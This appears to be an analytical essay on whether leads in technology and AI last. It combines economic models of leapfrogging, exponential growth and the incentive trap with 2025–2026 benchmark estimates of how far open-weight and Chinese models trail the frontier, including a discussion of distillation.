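Countries have also lost technological leads. In 1700 average income in the Netherlands was about 50% higher than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. Britain was still 27% ahead of the United States in 1870, but by 1950 the United States led by about 50%. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) suggest in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* that the leader falls behind because of its earlier success.

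Most of the time, they argue, technology improves gradually through experience, which favours the country already in front. Occasionally a completely different technology appears, and experience with the old one is of little use. The new technology will eventually be better, but nobody is good at it yet. Suppose a worker in the leading country earns $100 a day and a worker in the following country earns $50:

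| | Leading country | Following country |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output per worker, old method | 100 units | 40 units |
| Cost per unit, old method | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Daily output per worker, new method at first | 70 units | 70 units |
| Cost per unit, new method at first | $1.43 | $0.71 |

Switching would raise costs for companies in the leading country, so they keep the old method. Companies in the lagging country switch because it cuts their costs, and then they improve with practice. If they eventually reach 200 units a day, their country takes the lead. Brezis and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the 18th century. The Dutch were doing well from shipping, banking and trade and saw little reason to take up cotton spinning, while the English, who were poorer, took it up.

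In this model, no company in the leading country accepts higher costs for a few years to learn the new method, because whatever one company learns immediately becomes available to every other company in the country. Each does better by waiting for others to learn first. A government could in principle solve this with a subsidy, if it could tell which new technology would turn out to be better.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging. Wages must be much higher in the leading country, the new technology must at first seem worse to experienced producers, old skills must be of little use with it, and it must have much more room to improve. They illustrate the theory with historical examples but do not test it. They also thought in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

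Their model assumes that knowledge spreads easily within a country but not between countries. In memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found that it spread as easily between countries as within them. Leapfrogging of this kind may therefore have been more common when engineers learned mainly from others in their own country.

### How far AI resembles these cases

AI belongs with personal computers in Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme, since the technology is advancing and the market is growing very fast. Customers choose models largely for their quality, which also puts pioneers at a disadvantage. Like memory chips, AI models come in short generations, and knowledge of how to make them spreads to rivals in other countries.

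OpenAI may be less exposed than this suggests, because it resembles Pampers more than Chux. Jasper and others sold AI writing tools before ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT led when the market began to grow quickly. Google's slowness to release a chatbot resembles the delay that Igami found among disk-drive makers, since a chatbot's answer can replace a page of search results that carries advertisements.

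However, the studies of pioneers measured market share, not capability, so they are a better guide to whether ChatGPT will keep its users than to whether OpenAI will have the best model. The theory of leapfrogging between countries applies even less directly, because it depends on wages being lower in the country that is behind, and AI labs spend much more on compute than on wages.

The comparison with memory chips is weakest on what carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow measured how well factories learned to produce a chip that engineers had already designed. An AI lab can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so its experience matters mainly for developing the next model, and it can reuse much of its code, data and research. A lab can also use its current model to do research for the next one, which a memory chip maker could not do with a chip.

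## What happens to a head start when everyone grows exponentially?

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs, both improve exponentially, and Birch is six months behind. Alder's advantage may stay the same, grow or disappear, depending on how fast each lab improves, how much Birch learns from Alder, whether better AI speeds up research, and whether the technology has a limit.

### Equal growth rates

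If capability doubles every *d* months and Birch is *L* months behind Alder, Alder's capability after *t* months is 2^(*t*/*d*) times its starting level, and Birch's is 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*) times Alder's starting level. Dividing Alder's capability by Birch's gives 2^(*L*/*d*), which doesn't depend on *t*, so the ratio between them never changes.

The same head start gives a larger lead when the doubling time is shorter. A six-month head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, and by a factor of 3.2 if it is 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time and starts Alder at a time horizon of 16 hours.

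| Month | Alder | Birch | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 5 hours | 3.2 | 11 hours |
| 12 | 161 hours | 51 hours | 3.2 | 110 hours |
| 24 | 1,625 hours | 512 hours | 3.2 | 1,113 hours |

The difference grows a hundredfold in two years, although Birch is never more than six months behind. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch warn that if China developed economically transformative AI before the United States, the gap between their economies could grow exponentially. That gap would grow exponentially even if the United States followed a few years later and then grew just as fast. The United States would become ever poorer relative to China only if it kept growing more slowly.

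For a customer with one particular job, the time lead matters most. At month 12 only Alder can do a 150-hour job, and by month 18 Birch can do it too. So Alder has the market for each new kind of job to itself for at most six months, however large the difference in hours becomes.

The time lead also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, a six-month lead stays at 7 or 8 points. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark may show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. If that is right, "3.2 times" describes time horizons, not ability in general, but we can still ask when Birch will reach Alder's present level.

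A change in the doubling time can help either lab. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6. If it falls for both labs on the same day, perhaps because someone has published a better training method, Alder stays 1.8 times ahead, but Birch can make up the difference in about three months instead of six. If each lab speeds up only when its own models reach a certain level, Alder speeds up six months before Birch, and the ratio rises from 1.8 to 3.2 during those six months.

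### A follower that grows faster

Now suppose Birch starts 12 months after Alder, from the same level, but doubles its capability every 3.0 months while Alder takes 3.6. Birch catches up when both have completed the same number of doublings. If this happens *t* months after Alder starts, then *t*/3.6 = (*t* − 12)/3.0, which gives *t* = 72. In general, a follower that starts *L* months late catches up *L* × *d*₁/(*d*₁ − *d*₂) months after the leader starts, where *d*₁ is the leader's doubling time and *d*₂ is the follower's.

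| Birch's doubling time | Month when Birch draws level | Growth in Alder's capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 144 | About a trillionfold |
| 3.0 months | 72 | About a millionfold |
| 2.4 months | 36 | About a thousandfold |
| 1.8 months | 24 | About a hundredfold |

Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually outweighs any head start, but this can take a very long time. If both labs started with a time horizon of one hour, by month 72 they could both do jobs that would take a person about 500 working years. Something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would probably have decided the race by then. A follower that improves only slightly faster therefore can't count on catching up.

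By the same arithmetic, a leader that improves faster extends its lead. If Alder had the doubling time of 3.0 months and Birch had 3.6, the ratio of Alder's level to Birch's would double every 18 months for as long as both kept up those rates.

### Growth that feeds on itself

If better models speed up research, the doubling time can keep shrinking. A simple formula for this is *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *A* is capability, *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Capability doubles whenever the time left before *T* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

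Suppose *T* is 24 months for Alder, and Birch follows the same path three months later. Birch's capability is then 1/(27 − *t*), and the ratio of Alder's capability to Birch's is (27 − *t*)/(24 − *t*). The table scales capability so that Alder starts at 1.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
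| 23 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

Alder's lead stays at three months throughout, but the resulting gap in capability grows. At the start hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two labs, but a month before the end Alder is four times as capable. Gentler feedback has a similar effect. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting from four months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival at month 4 and 5.7 times as capable at month 16.

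A curve of this kind can fit centuries of data before it fails. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. More people had produced more technology, which had fed more people. Yakovenko found in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that population did enter a phase of such growth around 1700, and that extending this curve gives an infinite population in 2030.

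But population growth slowed in the 1960s, as *1960* (Alexander, 2019) recounts, and in November 2026 a little over eight billion people were alive. Better technology was no longer producing more people at the old rate, which broke the feedback loop between them. AI research has its own feedback loop, which could also break. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the key question as whether AI that improves AI can keep accelerating progress without a growing supply of compute.

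### When knowledge reaches the follower

The example so far assumes that Birch learns nothing from Alder. In practice, some of what Alder learns spills over to Birch, and Birch can also train its models on the outputs of Alder's stronger ones, which is called distillation.

Ratios are easier to handle here as natural logarithms. One log unit is a factor of about 2.72, and 0.4 log units is a factor of about 1.5. Suppose Alder's better research would widen the gap by 0.4 log units a year if nothing leaked, while leakage closes it at a rate of 80% a year. A gap of *g* log units then changes by 0.4 − 0.8*g* a year. It grows when *g* is below 0.5 and shrinks when *g* is above 0.5, so it settles at 0.5, a ratio of about 1.65.

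The head start has no effect on where the ratio ends up. If Alder begins five times ahead, it is 2.7 times ahead after one year and 1.8 times ahead after three. If the two begin level, Alder is 1.3 times ahead after one year and 1.6 times ahead after three. In this model Alder keeps a permanent advantage, but only by making new discoveries every year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ratio of 1.65 is a lead of about two and a half months.

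Secrecy can be as valuable as research. If Alder cut the leakage from 80% to 40%, the ratio would settle at 2.7, the same result as doubling the rate at which its better research widens the gap. This gives labs a strong reason to hide what works. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Nobody outside the labs knows how quickly innovations leak to competitors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that if many developers can easily copy an innovation, a second lab will catch up soon after the first. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much less computing a later model can need. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for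 a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 released about five months earlier. But DeepSeek had developed some of the improvements itself, and these figures leave out earlier experiments, so the difference doesn't measure leakage alone.

The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall as much as 60-fold a year, compared with a common estimate of threefold for algorithmic progress in general. One commenter thought 60 was too high, partly because developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, but agreed that three was too low.

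Even a 60-fold saving wouldn't necessarily let a follower take the lead, because it applies only to capabilities that somebody has already reached. Once Birch draws level with Alder, it has nobody left to copy and gets no saving on further progress. Copying can explain why followers stay close, but to overtake the leader they need better research, more compute or luck.

### When the technology reaches a limit

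Many technologies improve exponentially at first, then slow as they approach a limit. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) cites an analysis by Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, which found that a logistic curve, which levels off, describes growth in computing better than an endless exponential. If *A* is the level a technology has reached and *K* is its limit, then on a logistic curve the ratio of what has been achieved to what remains, *A*/(*K* − *A*), doubles at regular intervals.

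The next table sets the limit at 100 and keeps Birch six months behind, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 11 | 50 | 24 | 2.1 | 26 |
| 23 | 90 | 74 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 35 | 99 | 97 | 1.0 | 2 |

Birch is still six months behind at the end, but almost nobody would care. Someone looking only at the first year would see the difference between the labs nearly quadruple and might conclude that Alder was winning easily.

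Customers' needs may also set a limit. If a program already transcribes speech with one error in a thousand words, most people won't pay much extra for one error in two thousand. AI can reach this limit in transcription while it is still improving quickly in scientific research. A leader's advantage can therefore disappear from one kind of work after another, even while the most advanced AI keeps improving as quickly as before.

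### When starting later means finishing sooner

Under some conditions, a head start is a disadvantage. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), astronomers at the University of Arizona asked whether someone with a long calculation to run should buy a computer now or wait and buy a faster one later. The paper is lighthearted, but its mathematics is sound.

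Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months, and a job would take *N* months on one bought today. After a wait of *s* months, a new computer is 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, so the job will finish at month *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18). For a job of 60 months, the results are:

| Months of waiting | Months of computing | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Month 60 |
| 12 | 38 | Month 50 |
| 22 | 26 | Month 48 |
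| 36 | 15 | Month 51 |
| 60 | 6 | Month 66 |

Each extra month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the job by about ln 2/18, or 3.9%, of the time it would then take. Waiting therefore brings the finish date forward only while the job would take more than 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months. A shorter job should start immediately, while a job that would take *N* months today, with *N* above 26, should wait until computers are fast enough to do it in 26 months. That wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, or about 22 months for the 60-month job.

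The exact starting time hardly matters. Anyone who waits between one and three years finishes within about three months of the earliest possible date. Someone could wait more than four years and still finish no later than someone who started immediately.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, turned this into a race between two research groups trying to solve the same problem. If the first group buys the best computer available and keeps it, it wins only if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years (the same 26 months). If the calculation takes longer, a group that waits for the right moment to buy will overtake it.

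The threshold is always the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, so slower progress raises it and makes waiting less useful. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the beginning of the end of easy improvements in computing to around 2000, just after the Arizona paper came out. If computers took 36 months to double in speed, the threshold would be 52 months, and waiting the optimal time would finish the 60-month job less than a month sooner than starting immediately.

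### Overtaken on the way to a star

Space travel has the same problem on a larger scale. In A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944), a crew spends 500 years travelling to Alpha Centauri and finds it already settled by people who left later in faster ships. If every crew expects to be overtaken, nobody may ever leave. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) called this an incentive trap and calculated the best time to leave.

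Kennedy's example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, explains that the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe. If the available speed doubles every 100 years, the threshold is 100/ln 2, or about 144 years of travel. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer, which is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Nobody who left earlier or later would arrive before that crew, so people can escape the trap if they can predict the growth rate.

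In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 probe and found that top speeds had doubled every 15 years. At that rate, the best time to leave in Kennedy's example of interstellar travel is in about 137 years, and the journey takes 22. The wait and the journey together take about 160 years instead of 780, only because the assumed growth rate is different.

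Heller also took into account that no ship can reach Alpha Centauri in less than 4.3 years, the time light takes. Each improvement therefore saves less time as ships get faster. Once a ship can travel at about 20% of the speed of light, waiting for a faster one no longer means arriving sooner.

### How long should a lab train a model?

A lab faces a version of this choice whenever it trains a large model. In *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a lab wants to do as much useful computation as possible before a fixed deadline. If it starts earlier, the run is longer, but the chips and methods are worse. The best length, like the Arizona threshold, is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate, in log units, of everything that improves with waiting.

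The first estimate of the best length for a training run was 3.6 years, assuming only that chips improve. Including better training methods cut it to 1.2 years, and also including budgets that grow each year cut it to six and a half months. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that each year chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and methods become three times as efficient. This gave a best length of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of about 6 to 14. Training runs had been growing 1.4 times longer each year and were on course to reach this limit around 2027.

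On those assumptions, if a lab commits to an 18-month run and a rival spends the same money on a run starting nine months later, the rival has about 40% more effective computation by the same date. A lab can therefore fall behind by starting a big project too early, particularly when methods are improving fast.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered labs that add new chips during a run. This removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget, because the lab can spend new money as it arrives. But the training method may be largely fixed once a run begins, so progress in methods still favours shorter runs.

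### Why waiting is usually a bad way to race

The case for waiting assumes that a group that starts early never upgrades its computer. Suppose instead that the group with the 60-month job starts at once, keeps its completed work and buys a new computer after 23 months. It finishes at month 38, ten months before the group that waited. If it could move to the newest computer every month, it would finish around month 31. This costs more than buying one machine, but AI labs already buy chips continually, and they can reuse code and data from one model to the next.

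People who start early also learn from the work. One reader of Centauri Dreams described a calculation that ran for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have taken less than two hours on an old home computer. But the reader learned from writing and testing the program, and would have missed that by waiting. In the 60-month example, the group that waits finishes a year ahead, but it loses that lead if it then needs more than a year to learn what the early group already knows.

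The same reader pointed out that waiting works only for people who don't make the computers. If every customer waited for next year's machine, manufacturers would have no revenue to develop it. AI labs are in the manufacturers' position. Much of the progress a waiting lab would hope to use comes from labs that didn't wait, and a lab that stopped would depend entirely on what leaked from its rivals.

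Waiting is riskier still when only the first to finish gets the prize. Suppose a discovery might take either 20 or 60 months of computing on today's machines, with equal probability. A group that starts now will finish at month 20 or month 60, for an average of 40. A group that waits 22 months will finish at month 31 or month 48, for an average of 39. The averages are almost the same, but the group that waits has a 50% chance of losing the prize before it has bought a computer. If nobody else were competing, waiting would only delay its discovery by about 11 months in that case.

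Competitors also win many prizes during the race. Prasad and Welch distinguish races with a finishing line from races to stay ahead of a rival at all times, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. A lab that waits 22 months to start the ideal project has no new model to sell in the meantime, and Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue from each model to help pay for the next. The waiting calculation is therefore more useful for timing a single training run than for deciding whether to enter the race.

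### What decides which case applies to AI

The growth rates of the leader and its followers are the easiest facts to measure, because labs release models often and outsiders test them. But a follower that improves faster than the leader may be copying it, and will then slow down as it gets close, or may be doing better research, and will then overtake it. It can be impossible to tell which is happening until the follower catches up.

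Leakage and feedback are harder to measure, and they work against each other. Suppose capability follows the self-feeding formula, with *T* at 24 months and Birch three months behind, and leakage also closes the gap at a rate of 80% a year. For about the first ten months, leakage is stronger and the ratio falls slightly. After that, feedback is stronger, and the ratio rises to about 1.2 at month 21 and 1.6 at month 23, compared with 2 and 4 without leakage. So if progress is speeding itself up, a shrinking gap is weak evidence that the gap will keep shrinking. A leader that expected this would have good reason to become more secretive as its research accelerated.

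Limits matter most when they arrive before the other effects have had time to build. If compute runs short at month 18, Alder is at most 1.5 times ahead in the self-feeding example and never reaches the point where a three-month lead puts it four times ahead. A shortage that affected only Birch would widen the gap, because Alder could continue while Birch stood still. The effect on the lead therefore depends on whether the limit is in the technology itself, where every lab will eventually meet it, or in the supply of something that one lab can buy more of than another.

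## How long do leads in AI last?

The best AI model usually stays in first place for a few weeks. The group of companies near the top changes much more slowly, and most estimates put other developers three to ten months behind it.

### Seven weeks at the top

Claude 3 Opus took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and July 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months according to Epoch AI. At least three more models have led since July: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

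Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how small the steps can be:

| Took the lead | Model | Company | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 14 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 49 |
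| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 47 |

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, then took the lead by one point, according to the news site ProPakistani. Six models had led in under seven months, but the lead had passed between companies only four times, because OpenAI twice overtook its own model.

Some of these changes may not have been real. No model in the table beat the one before it by as much as two points, and Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for each score is more than ten points wide. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, xAI's Grok 4 was slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and never led. In the May 2026 data, it was slightly ahead of every earlier model, which would have put it in first place for about a month.

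Labs also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days in the one before that. Fifty-one days is just over seven weeks, about as long as a model typically stays at the top. If labs divide the same progress into smaller steps, each model leads for less time even when the gap between the labs has not narrowed.

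Apart from Grok 4, whose month in the lead is doubtful, every model that has led since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These three companies are also close together. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 within eight weeks of its release. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. Which of those two is better depends on the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark of specialised jobs such as chip design and law, but found it bad at software engineering.

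### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure how far behind a follower is by finding the first day on which a leader's model reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the model was 64 days behind.

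By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. If a developer releases a model every six months and is two months behind on each release day, it is eight months behind just before the next release and five months behind on average. An estimate made on release day therefore understates the follower's average lag.

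The choice of test matters even more. Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and within weeks people had placed it anywhere from slightly ahead of the frontier to more than seven months behind. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made three of the five comparisons here:

| Test | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Agent tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
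| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.5 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from the day the weights came out (Raschka) | 3.1 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (scaling01) | More than 7 months behind |

The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does well. Moonshot's own announcement listed 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the list. Cloutier and colleagues, whose tests put Kimi K3 ahead, still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

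Even a single index gives a wide range of estimates for the lead. The 5.3-month figure is based on a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 153.9 and 158.2. By Epoch AI's May scores, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the lower figure seven months before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.5 had reached the upper one less than three months before it. Leading models score so close together that a small error in the score can cause a large error in the estimated lead.

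### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Estimates for whole groups of models are a little more stable. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models were three months behind state-of-the-art closed models. Edwards and Emberson repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found a lag of four months, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted curves to METR's time horizons in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which are government bodies, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The October and September figures for cybersecurity and furniture assembly are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

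| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
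| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at following furniture assembly in photographs | About 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups are not the same. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

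A model half a year behind the leader can still be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For someone worried about misuse, the follower's current abilities may matter more than the size of the lead.

### Public tests and private ones

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, reports the largest published lag. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones.

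Developers can train a model on public benchmark questions, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the internet, and they can also train it on similar tasks. A follower that does more of this than the leader will look closer than it is. According to the study, the gap in real work is probably wider still, because large closed labs learn from many business customers and depend less on benchmark scores for their reputation.

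But some of the private results may exaggerate the gap. People who run private tests often have outside companies host the open-weight models so that the questions don't reach the developer, but a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised OpenAI's scores.

The study's method also produces larger numbers than Raschka's. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. Suppose a closed model scores 54% in January, another scores 57% in April, and an open model scores 57% in July. The open model passes the 50% threshold six months late and the 55% threshold three months late, and the study counts both lags. Raschka would count only the three months since April.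 But this difference in method can't explain why private tests show a larger lag than public ones, because the study treated both the same way.

### Looking backwards and forwards

A time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so nobody can measure it until the follower gets there. Nearly all the published figures instead give the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The two measures are equal when both sides improve steadily, but the first is longer when the leader has just made a large jump.

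Anthropic made such a jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need until March 2027 to match it, 11 months after it appeared, or about eight and a half months if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis scale. Fable 5.1 scores higher on Epoch AI's index than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, which would make the forward gap less than seven months. However, Kimi K3 had also compared better on the Artificial Analysis scale than on Epoch AI's index, so the projection may still prove right on Epoch AI's index.

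Public scores also don't count the time that models spend inside a lab before release. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, but the public couldn't use a model of similar strength until Fable 5 came out. A follower that matched Fable 5 on its release day would have appeared level with Anthropic while being at least three and a half months behind what Anthropic's staff were using.

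Followers have unreleased models as well, so only the difference between their release delays and the leaders' affects the lag. scaling01 guesses that American labs' more thorough safety testing adds about a month. Long delays also aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos's training ended. Leaving out these delays probably makes the estimated lag too small today, but that doesn't mean the estimate has become less accurate since 2023.

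### Is the gap closing?

Studies disagree even on whether leads are getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are very few, and the result depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of each. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests.

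In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds that open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

Part of this contradiction comes from the starting date. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. V3 only matched the ten-month-old Claude 3 Opus, while R1 matched the four-month-old o1-preview. The gap has closed a great deal since V3, but starting the comparison a month later, with R1, makes any narrowing much harder to show because the gap was already much smaller.

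Extending the trends into the future gives equally different answers. scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would make up a 4.4-month lag in less than a year. But METR's newer estimate is that time horizons at the frontier double every 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would fall further behind. None of these projections accounts for the fact that a follower may slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

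The gap seems to have moved up and down within a range of a few months since early 2025, with no trend strong enough to appear on every test.

### How knowledge reaches followers

Followers with far less money have stayed this close mainly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how they do it.

As in other industries, knowledge spreads through published papers, gossip and people who change jobs, such as the researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral. A rival can also work out a method from a finished product and a few hints. A small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

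Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done at all. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a lab that wanted models to reason at length had to risk its compute on an idea that might fail. Afterwards, other labs knew the idea could work, and several had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1.

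These spillovers help the leaders too. Large labs read academic papers, and they can study any model whose weights are public and hire researchers away from smaller rivals. If everyone copies an idea, a lab with ten times as much compute as its rivals keeps that advantage. Copying also takes time. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it appeared would have to train its own. If that took three months, the leader would have made three more months of progress by then.

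### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. If the stronger model's answers include the steps of its reasoning, the follower's model learns those as well.

Distillation doesn't require much data by industry standards. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

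DeepSeek's own experiments show where the method works. It used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Model | Parameters in use | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
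| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model is about a twenty-fifth the size of R1 but keeps most of R1's score in mathematics. On GPQA, a science test with four possible answers to each question, it does little better than guessing. A small model can learn a way of working through problems, but it has less room for facts. Distilled models may therefore look best on the narrow tests that developers most often quote.

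Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills. But to become good at long tasks, a model usually still has to attempt them itself and learn from the results, which takes a lot of compute. The leader can also limit what others copy by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview, but it gives up revenue by doing so.

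### What ten times the compute is worth

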